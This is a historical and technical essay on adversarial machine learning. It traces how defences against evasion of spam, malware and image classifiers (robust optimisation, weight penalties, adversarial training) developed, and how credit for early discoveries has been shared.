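This is a best case for the defence, because the filter used the spammer's exact costs and faced the attack it was designed for, from a spammer who assumed that it was still ordinary naive Bayes. Dalvi and colleagues also let the two sides keep adapting to each other. When spammers attacked by adding words, the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. Spammers used the most effective good words so heavily that the next filter stopped treating them as signs of legitimate mail. The spammers then dropped those words,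 and the words became signs of legitimate mail again.

Biggio and Roli describe this work as repeated retraining on simulated attacks and compare it with adversarial training. Their description fits the repeated game better than the main experiment, in which the filter's owner recalculated a probability and did not train on altered messages. Both methods centre on working out the attacker's best response to a classifier and fitting the classifier to it. But unlike the attacker in adversarial training, the spammer incurs a penalty for each change. The spammer also disguises only spam, whereas adversarial training usually alters images of every class.

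Timing is probably the most important difference. The 2004 filter was adjusted once, for one predicted attack, whereas adversarial training computes new attacks against the current network throughout training. This prevents the network from ending up with a defence that works only against earlier attacks.

### Training against the worst case

Robust optimisation removes the taking of turns by writing both sides into one problem:

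minimise over w and b: Σ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of loss(yᵢ, g(xᵢ + δᵢ))

The maximum in this formula represents the attack, which alters each training example xᵢ by the most damaging permitted change δᵢ, and the minimum represents training, which looks for the classifier that does best under that attack. Mądry and colleagues made the formula the basis of their work on deep networks in 2017, but researchers had applied robust optimisation to classifiers since at least 2002.

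For a linear classifier, one can solve the inner problem by hand. Support vector machines use the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b)), which is zero if the example is on the correct side with a margin of at least 1 and otherwise rises in a straight line as the margin shrinks. A change δ alters the margin by y(w·δ). The dual norm ‖w‖* is defined as the largest value that w·δ can take when ‖δ‖ is at most 1, so the attacker can reduce the margin by exactly ε‖w‖*. Since the hinge loss never falls as the margin shrinks, the worst loss is:

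max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b) + ε‖w‖*)

The l-infinity and l1 norms are duals of each other, and the l2 norm is its own dual. An l-infinity attacker therefore gains ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, as before, and an l1 attacker gains ε times the largest absolute value.

Take an example with the features (1, 0.25) and the label +1, an offset b of zero, and a budget of 0.6. Three classifiers give it the same score, but the attacks affect them differently:

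| Weights | Score before the attack | After the best l-infinity attack | After the best l1 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2.5, 0) | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| (2.25, 1) | 2.5 | 0.55 | 1.15 |
| (2, 2) | 2.5 | 0.1 | 1.3 |

The hinge loss is positive only for scores below 1, so training against the l-infinity attack would favour the first classifier, which ignores the weaker feature. Under the l1 attack, the third classifier keeps the largest margin.

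This explains why spam researchers were right to spread the weight evenly over the words. A spammer who can add only a limited number of words has something close to an l1 budget, and the matching penalty, on the largest weight, evens out the weights. Biggio and Roli report that penalties matched to the attacker's budget significantly outperformed the earlier rules of thumb. Even weights have not held up well as a defence outside spam, for example against attacks on the hardened version of DREBIN.

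In 2006, Amir Globerson and Sam Roweis considered an attacker who deletes features instead of adding them. If the attacker can set one feature to zero, deleting the one that contributes most to the right answer does the most damage. In the example, this deletion leaves the three classifiers with scores of 0, 0.25 and 0.5, so even weights also protect best against this attack. The closest common practice in deep learning is dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training. Dropout reduces overfitting, but Goodfellow and colleagues found that it did not make networks significantly less vulnerable. Random deletions do much less damage than the worst ones, and an attacker who changes every pixel slightly doesn't delete any features.

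### What a weight penalty protects against

Ordinary support vector machines already have a penalty on large weights, which designers add to prevent overfitting. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that this penalty is equivalent to training against an attacker. If no linear classifier separates the training data perfectly, then for every w and b:

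max over Σ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ c of Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·(xᵢ − δᵢ) + b)) = Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)) + c‖w‖*

The left side is the total hinge loss after the worst attack, and the right side is the ordinary loss plus a weight penalty. The two are equal because one unit of change can raise the total loss by at most ‖w‖*, and it can raise the loss by that much on any example the classifier already gets wrong. Since the data are not separable, there is always such an example, and the attacker can achieve the maximum increase by using the whole budget on it.

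The attacker in this theorem has one budget c for the entire training set. With 1,000 examples and a budget of 10, the attacker can change each example by an average of 0.01, but a spammer can alter every message by the full amount. If each of m examples had its own budget of c, the total could reach mc, which Xu and colleagues consider far too pessimistic for their purposes. They mention spammers, but they mainly wanted to explain why support vector machines do well on new data, by treating test examples as slightly altered copies of training examples.

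Biggio and Roli summarise the theorem as an equivalence between weight penalties and robust optimisation, but they leave out that the examples share a single budget. This omission makes ordinary support vector machines sound safer than they are. If each example has its own budget, the term ε‖w‖* goes inside each example's loss, as in the formula above, and the result is no longer a standard support vector machine.

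The theorem also has a version for kernels, but it assumes that the attacker perturbs examples in the kernel's feature space, not in the space of files or images. With an RBF kernel, the training data are always separable in feature space, so the penalised loss is only an upper bound on the loss under attack. This bound can be far above the actual loss, and it is consistent with the 2013 attacks that got PDF malware past SVMs with RBF kernels.

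Goodfellow and colleagues derived the version with separate budgets for logistic regression in 2014. With ζ(z) = log(1 + eᶻ) as the loss and an l-infinity attacker, training minimises the average of:

ζ(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))

The ε‖w‖₁ term looks much like an ordinary l1 penalty on the weights, but it sits inside the loss, so its effect nearly vanishes for examples that the model classifies correctly with confidence. If ε‖w‖₁ is 1, the attack raises the loss by only 0.011 for an example with a margin of 5, because the model still classifies it correctly by a wide margin. For an example on the boundary, the attack raises the loss by 0.62. A separate penalty of the same size would add 1 in both cases, so weight decay, as such penalties are called in deep learning, exaggerates what an attacker can do even to a linear model.

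### Why the formula did not extend to deep networks

A deep network has no single weight vector whose dual norm gives the attacker's gain. Penalising the weights of each layer assumes that the attacker can push every unit in its worst direction independently, which overestimates the possible damage, and more so as units are added. Goodfellow and colleagues tried such a penalty on the first layer of a maxout network for MNIST digits. With a coefficient of 0.0025, the network got stuck at more than 5% error on its training data. Smaller coefficients let it learn but did not improve its accuracy. Adversarial training worked well on the same kind of network with an ε of 0.25, a hundred times larger.

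Another way to extend the linear result is to penalise the gradient at each training image, since near that image the gradient has the same effect as the weight vector w in a linear classifier. Biggio and Roli describe several such methods and note that they are sometimes equivalent to robust optimisation. These methods work only over distances where the network is roughly linear, and a small gradient at one point does not guarantee that the network is safe a short distance away.

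Researchers therefore had to run actual attacks during training. Szegedy's group had done so in 2013, but its search for the smallest damaging change was too slow for extensive experiments. With the much quicker fast gradient sign method, Goodfellow and colleagues could train on an equal mixture of two losses:

½ J(x, y) + ½ J(x + ε sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)), y)

After this training, the maxout network's error on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Its error on ordinary digits also fell, from 0.94% to an average of 0.78% for the best version, although that version was also larger. Networks trained instead on images with random noise of the same size still got 86% to 90% of attacked digits wrong.

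When the defended network was wrong, its average confidence was still 81.4%. Its 17.9% error rate was measured using the same one-step attack it had trained on. Dalvi's test and Lowd and Meek's retrained spam filters had the same weakness. Mądry and colleagues instead trained against their many-step attack, which is slower but approximates the worst case much better.

One-step training can still lead to catastrophic overfitting, in which a network abruptly loses its resistance to stronger attacks with no visible sign in its training loss. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast method that avoided this failure in only half of its training runs. With an added safeguard, it avoided the failure in all four runs and correctly classified 50.45% of CIFAR-10 photographs under attacks that changed each pixel value by up to 8/255. The only method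 that scored higher in that comparison used many-step attacks and needed several times as much computation.

### When the attack moves the features

In a spam filter, the feature "contains the word *meeting*" changes only if the spammer writes "meeting". A deep network computes its features from the pixels, and an attacker can change all those features at once without visibly changing the picture, so hardening the part of the system that makes the final decision may be useless.

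*Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?* (Melis, Demontis and colleagues, 2017) describes tests on the iCub robot, whose deep network passes 4,096 numbers per picture to a support vector machine. When the robot encounters a new object, it can retrain the support vector machine quickly, but it doesn't have the computing power to retrain the network.

The rule for rejecting unfamiliar pictures changes only the support vector machine. With an RBF kernel, its scores fall with distance from the training examples, and if no class receives a positive score, the robot declines to answer and asks a person. With this rule, accuracy rose slightly under weak attacks. Melis and colleagues think the small changes moved the pictures' features into empty regions, where the machine could reject them as abnormal.

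Larger changes to a picture moved its features out of the empty regions and into the middle of the class the attacker had chosen, where the rule was useless. Stricter thresholds made attacks harder but caused more mistakes on ordinary pictures.

Melis and colleagues also measured how unstable the features were. They changed each picture by an l2 distance of 10, which is less than a twentieth of a grey level per value when spread evenly over all 49,152 values. Random changes of this size moved the features by an average of 0.022, while changes calculated by the attack moved them by 2.386, more than a hundred times as far. They concluded that a lasting repair requires retraining the network itself so that small changes to a picture produce small changes in its features.

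The rejection rule's failure at large budgets was predictable from the mimicry term in the 2013 attack on PDF detectors, since a file in the middle of a cluster of legitimate ones is not far from the training data. Researchers nevertheless proposed many detectors of abnormal inputs for deep networks. *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries* (Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal, 2018) reports that modified versions of existing attacks had by then got past both the detectors and other defences.

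The older work did not describe the hundredfold difference between random and calculated changes to the features. Designers of spam and malware detectors chose features by hand and worried that attackers would imitate legitimate values. They had no reason to study learned features that changed sharply when the input barely changed.

### Robust image classifiers in 2026

Adversarial training is still the most widely studied defence. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 defended models with ordinary ones. The models come from RobustBench, a public ranking that tests every entry with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four strong attacks. These are the top entries for each kind of image and budget, with the most accurate ordinary classifier for comparison:

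| Images | Budget | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on ordinary images | Best ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | l2, 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | l-infinity, 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | l-infinity, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.8% | 91% |

CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and ImageNet has 1,000. The newest models in the ranking date from 2024, so stronger ones may exist outside it.

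An ordinary CIFAR-10 network can have zero accuracy under the l-infinity attack in the first row, so 75% is a large improvement. It is still modest after more than a decade of work on a problem with ten classes and changes of at most eight grey levels. An attacker can make the best of these models misclassify about one in five of the photographs it would otherwise get right.

The last column somewhat overstates how much accuracy the defence loses, because the best ordinary classifiers have different designs and some learned from much more data. Bunzel therefore also compared each defended model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design. The average loss of accuracy on ordinary images was between 3.5 and 17.5 percentage points in these comparisons, depending on the images and the budget. About half of them used a similar design because nobody had published a figure for the identical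 one. For ImageNet, all the designs matched and the average loss was 8.5 points.

Defended models have been losing less accuracy on ordinary images. On ImageNet, their average accuracy on such images rose from 62.56% for models from 2019 to 77.35% for those from 2024. Some of that gain came from better network designs in general rather than better defences.

All of the figures in the table are upper limits, since even where the attacks used were strong, a stronger one could lower them. A certified result is a lower limit, backed by a proof that no permitted change can alter the answer. For a linear classifier, the proof only requires checking that the margin y(w·x + b) is greater than ε‖w‖*. Deep networks need much more elaborate proofs, and Cullina and colleagues wrote in 2018 that researchers had demonstrated defences with guarantees for networks of up to four layers.

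### What the older theory could predict

Someone who knew the linear theory in 2013 could have predicted that robustness would cost accuracy. Take the two independent features that Ilyas and colleagues' formula helped to analyse earlier: one averages ±1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the other averages ±0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The most accurate classifier gives them weights of 1 and 40. Now let an attacker change each feature by up to 0.2, which is enough to reverse the usual sign of the second:

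| Classifier | Accuracy on ordinary inputs | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Both features, weights 1 and 40 | 99% | 8% |
| First feature only | 84% | 79% |

The defender has to give up the more informative feature because it is also the more fragile one, and no better training method can avoid this. Dalvi's results would have suggested the opposite, since the new filter blocked as much spam under attack as naive Bayes did when there was no attack, and made fewer mistakes on legitimate mail. It could do so because the spammer's costs shaped the spammer's changes in ways the filter could recognise. A defender has less to recognise when the attacker has no fixed habits and can make any change within a budget at no cost.

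The same theory suggested that protection would be narrow, because the dual norm ties each defence to one kind of change. In the example with three classifiers, the best one against faint changes to every feature was the worst against a concentrated change. Deep networks behave in much the same way. For example, random lines defeated a digit classifier that withstood large l-infinity changes.

The amount of training data a robust network needs would have been harder to foresee. Cullina and colleagues studied this through the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. A straight line in the plane can do this for three points but not for four. The usual guarantees on how much data is enough for learning depend on this number. For linear classifiers, the VC dimension stays the same when an attacker may change each input within a norm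 ball, so the guarantee gets no worse. For other families, it can rise or fall by any amount, so the linear result can't be used to predict how much data a network needs. In practice, about a quarter of the defended CIFAR models in Bunzel's comparison used additional training data.

The older work also offered no view on whether a robust classifier would classify images as people do. Many researchers hoped so after 2013, because an ordinary network's reliance on details invisible to people seemed to be what separated it from human vision. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, a November 2026 study of 21 defended ImageNet classifiers, including several of the highest-ranked, reports that a network can learn to ignore small changes and still sort pictures in ways that people would not.

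## Whether the earlier work was overlooked

The claim that deep learning researchers overlooked the earlier work may mean that they didn't cite it, didn't know about it, or would have acted differently if they had known. Reference lists show whether they cited a paper but not why they left it out, and any answer about what they would have done is partly guesswork.

### The reference lists

Szegedy and colleagues cite 13 works in their 2013 paper. These cover image and speech networks, collections of images, word representations, and ways of finding out what a model has learned. None comes from research on spam, malware or security. The closest is a 2010 paper by David Baehrens and others that used gradients to explain a classifier's individual decisions. Golland's work on brain scans, which inspired the 2013 attack on PDF detectors, had a similar purpose, so both groups knew some of the research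 on explaining classifiers.

Szegedy's group did look for precedents in computer vision. They suggested adding adversarial examples to the training data and compared this with hard-negative mining, which trains a model further on the training examples it gets wrong. Dalvi and colleagues' filter, which allowed for the spammer's response, had a different aim, though it might seem a closer precedent. Szegedy's group reported that the extra training cut a small network's error on ordinary digits from 1.6% to below 1.2%, but they gave no figure for how well the network then withstood attacks.

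The omission is harder to excuse a year later. By December 2014, the PDF paper had been in print for almost 15 months, but Goodfellow and colleagues cite 19 works, and again none comes from the security literature. Their related work section discusses only the paper by Szegedy's group and two very recent follow-ups. They credit Szegedy's group with discovering that several kinds of model, including simple linear ones, are vulnerable, although Dalvi, Lowd and Meek had shown this for linear spam filters about ten years earlier. They also describe adversarial training as a game against an adversary and as a way to minimise worst-case error. Dalvi and colleagues had described such a game in 2004, and Xu and colleagues had analysed the worst-case error of support vector machines in 2008.

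Leaving out the spam papers is defensible, because adding twenty words to an e-mail is not a small change in the sense that interested Goodfellow's group. The defence is weaker for leaving out a paper that had used gradients to attack neural networks.

The omission lasted only until 2016, when Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow cited the PDF paper in their study of transfer, and Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio cited it in their study of printed photographs. Goodfellow co-wrote both of these papers and the two that had left the PDF paper out. In *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training*, slides for a lecture at Berkeley that October, Goodfellow (2016) began the subject's history with Dalvi's spam filter.

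In 2017, Biggio and Roli complained that a growing number of papers wrongly dated the field to 2014. They cited 11 examples, classing three as computer vision and eight as computer security. The eight included the paper that proposed defensive distillation and one by Carlini and Wagner, so the complaint was not only about deep learning researchers who had never read a security paper. It was also milder than a charge of failing to cite earlier work, because Biggio and Roli wrote that these papers accept the wrong date "implicitly", and a paper can cite earlier work and still date the field to 2014.

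### What the researchers knew

Szegedy's group almost certainly did not get the idea from the PDF paper, since Goodfellow's 2012 e-mail about the finding predates it. Goodfellow calls the two discoveries "concurrent work" and acknowledges that Biggio's came out first. Biggio and Roli, who would gain most from a different account, agree, and they cite one of Goodfellow's talks as their source on how the groups' aims differed. In *What are adversarial examples?*, notes on a lecture Goodfellow gave at Stanford, Chadha (2020) adds that the altered picture looked so much like the original that anyone who tried the experiment would suspect a bug.

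By calling the work "concurrent", Goodfellow partly rejects the charge of rediscovery, because people can't rediscover something that others are discovering at the same time. His word seems the better one for the gradient attack on neural networks. Which discovery came first also depends on which dates one compares. In their timeline, Biggio and Roli date each work by its publication at a peer-reviewed conference or in a journal, which puts the paper by Szegedy's group in 2014, although it had been online since December 2013. If private records counted, Szegedy's group might come first, but there is no comparable record of when the PDF group had its idea.

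There is much less evidence about the spam papers. By 2011 they had been in print for years and were not hard to find. The 2007 workshop on adversarial environments was held at NIPS, where at least two of Szegedy's co-authors, Goodfellow and Ilya Sutskever, had published by 2012. Goodfellow does not say whether anyone in the group had read this work. The name "adversarial examples" is weak evidence that someone had. It resembles the titles of Dalvi and colleagues' *Adversarial Classification* and one of Lowd and Meek's papers, *Adversarial Learning*, but theorists often use "adversary" for any worst-case opponent.

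The surprise of Szegedy's group at the almost invisible changes also doesn't prove that the group was unaware of the earlier work. Spam researchers would probably have been surprised too, because the changes they studied were easy to see. Most likely, the group either did not know the spam papers or did not think they were relevant, since those papers were about which words to add to an advertisement and the group's own paper was about what image networks represent.

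### Whether knowing would have helped

In the spring of 2013, the security literature might have reassured a reader about deep networks. Many security researchers then believed that nonlinear classifiers were hard to evade, and they had not tried their methods on large image networks. Even in the September paper, the neural networks looked like the safest models. The older work would therefore have done little to help researchers discover the weakness. It was more useful after 2013, when they had to judge whether a model or a defence was secure.

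Šrndić and Laskov had trusted their RBF machine before the PDF paper showed how to evade such machines. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues similarly called RBF networks "resistant to adversarial examples" after a one-step attack. They could have learned from the earlier case to try a stronger attack before making that claim.

But Goodfellow seems to have kept this opinion after learning of the PDF paper. His 2016 lecture slides credit the paper, and one is headed "RBFs behave more intuitively". According to Chadha's notes, Goodfellow thought that a better way of training deep RBF networks might solve the whole problem. His view doesn't strictly contradict the PDF results, because he based it largely on the networks' low confidence when they were wrong.

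A defence from 2017 gives stronger evidence that knowing the earlier work was not enough. *Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, 2017), a set of slides for a NIPS workshop, opens with a history that again includes Dalvi's filter and the PDF paper. It then presents thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of zeros and ones, with more ones for brighter pixels. This made networks much more accurate under direct attacks, but Goodfellow listed as a caveat that it helped only slightly against adversarial examples made for other models.

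That combination should have been a warning because it is typical of gradient masking, as Goodfellow himself explained in June 2018. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had broken thermometer encoding earlier that year, and in 2013 the PDF paper had identified an early case of masking.

The older field may still have had something to teach. Carlini and Wagner, who exposed many weak defences, worked in computer security, and the habit of designing a new attack for each defence probably helped them. But people seem to learn this habit by attacking systems or watching others break their own. A researcher could easily read and cite a remark about flat gradients in a paper on PDF files without connecting it to a new defence for photographs.

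The older work could also have helped researchers define the problem. In the 2018 lecture, Goodfellow urges them to treat an attack as a formal game, with a list of possible actions and a cost function for each side, and warns that one side's loss need not equal the other's gain. The game that Dalvi and colleagues set up 14 years earlier met these requirements. Goodfellow says that small changes to photographs are not a security threat at present, and researchers who had started from the earlier game might have been slower to present them as one.

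Goodfellow also gives a reason to expect less from the older defences. If the attacker moves first, the defender can train on the attacks and usually wins, which Goodfellow considers little more interesting than ordinary ways of enlarging a training set. The case where the defender moves first and the attacker responds is hard and unsolved. Lowd and Meek's test of their retrained filters and Dalvi's main experiment were both much closer to the first case.

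Later researchers who knew of the 2013 attack did not adopt all of it. In notes for a course at Northeastern University, *CY 7790, Lecture 5*, Severi and Oprea (2021) point out that modern attacks leave out the mimicry term, which pulled a malicious file towards legitimate ones. They suggest the term may have been useful mainly because the datasets of 2013 were small and left large parts of the input space empty.

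### How later accounts share the credit

The PDF paper is now an established part of the field's history. Slides from a 2019 course at the University of Washington repeat Goodfellow's timeline almost word for word. Carlini (2018), a reading list for newcomers to the field, begins with the PDF paper, although Biggio and Roli had named one of Carlini's papers among those that implied the wrong starting date.

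The spam papers have received less credit. Severi and Oprea describe the two papers of 2013 as simultaneous discoveries and as the first to show that small changes to an input can fool a trained classifier. Their account is generous to Biggio and colleagues but leaves out Lowd and Meek's attack with nine added words. In the introduction to *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, a thesis on learning theory, Gourdeau (2023) likewise writes that Biggio's group observed the phenomenon independently and that Szegedy's group coined the name. Gourdeau also credits the PDF paper with distinguishing attacks on a trained model from attacks on its training data, a distinction Barreno and colleagues had made in 2006.

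The most official account is the taxonomy of attacks that NIST (2025) published to give machine learning and security a common terminology. In it, NIST defines an evasion attack as an attempt to produce adversarial examples. NIST credits Dalvi, Lowd and Meek with showing that adversarial examples exist for linear spam filters, and says that Szegedy's and Biggio's groups "independently discovered" how to find them with gradients.

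The taxonomy also traces evasion back to a 1988 paper by Michael Kearns and Ming Li. This seems to be a mistake, because Kearns and Li studied what a program can learn when an adversary has corrupted some of its training examples. In the 2006 taxonomy, that is a causative attack, not an evasion attack.

For particular methods, NIST still gives most of the credit to work on deep networks. It cites Mądry and colleagues for projected gradient descent, Papernot and colleagues for attacks through a substitute model, and Goodfellow's and Mądry's groups for adversarial training. Biggio and Roli trace all three ideas to earlier security research. NIST also says in its taxonomy that later methods improved on both attacks of 2013 by finding smaller changes to the input. This was progress on the problem Szegedy's group had set, but Biggio's group had never tried to minimize the change.

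The two sides still disagree about who first observed transfer. Goodfellow credits Szegedy's group, while Biggio and Roli claim the first experiment for the PDF paper. By publication date, the PDF paper came first for transfer between models of the same kind, and Szegedy's group came first for transfer between models of different designs.

Some accounts still leave out the security work. Cosma Shalizi's online notebook page *Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2018, last updated in July 2025) calls the paper by Szegedy's group "the first paper on the subject". The speaker biography in ACM's *Adversarial Machine Learning with Ian Goodfellow* says that Goodfellow "developed the first defenses against adversarial examples".

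Whether such statements are true depends on what counts as an adversarial example. The 2013 paper used the term for an image that had been changed very slightly. Goodfellow now prefers to use it for any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, however large the change, and says the term has no standard definition. Under this broader definition, spam padded with good words is an adversarial example, and Dalvi's filter defended against adversarial examples ten years before Goodfellow's defence. The biography is closer to the truth under the original definition, although Szegedy's group, which included Goodfellow, had already trained a network on such images in 2013.
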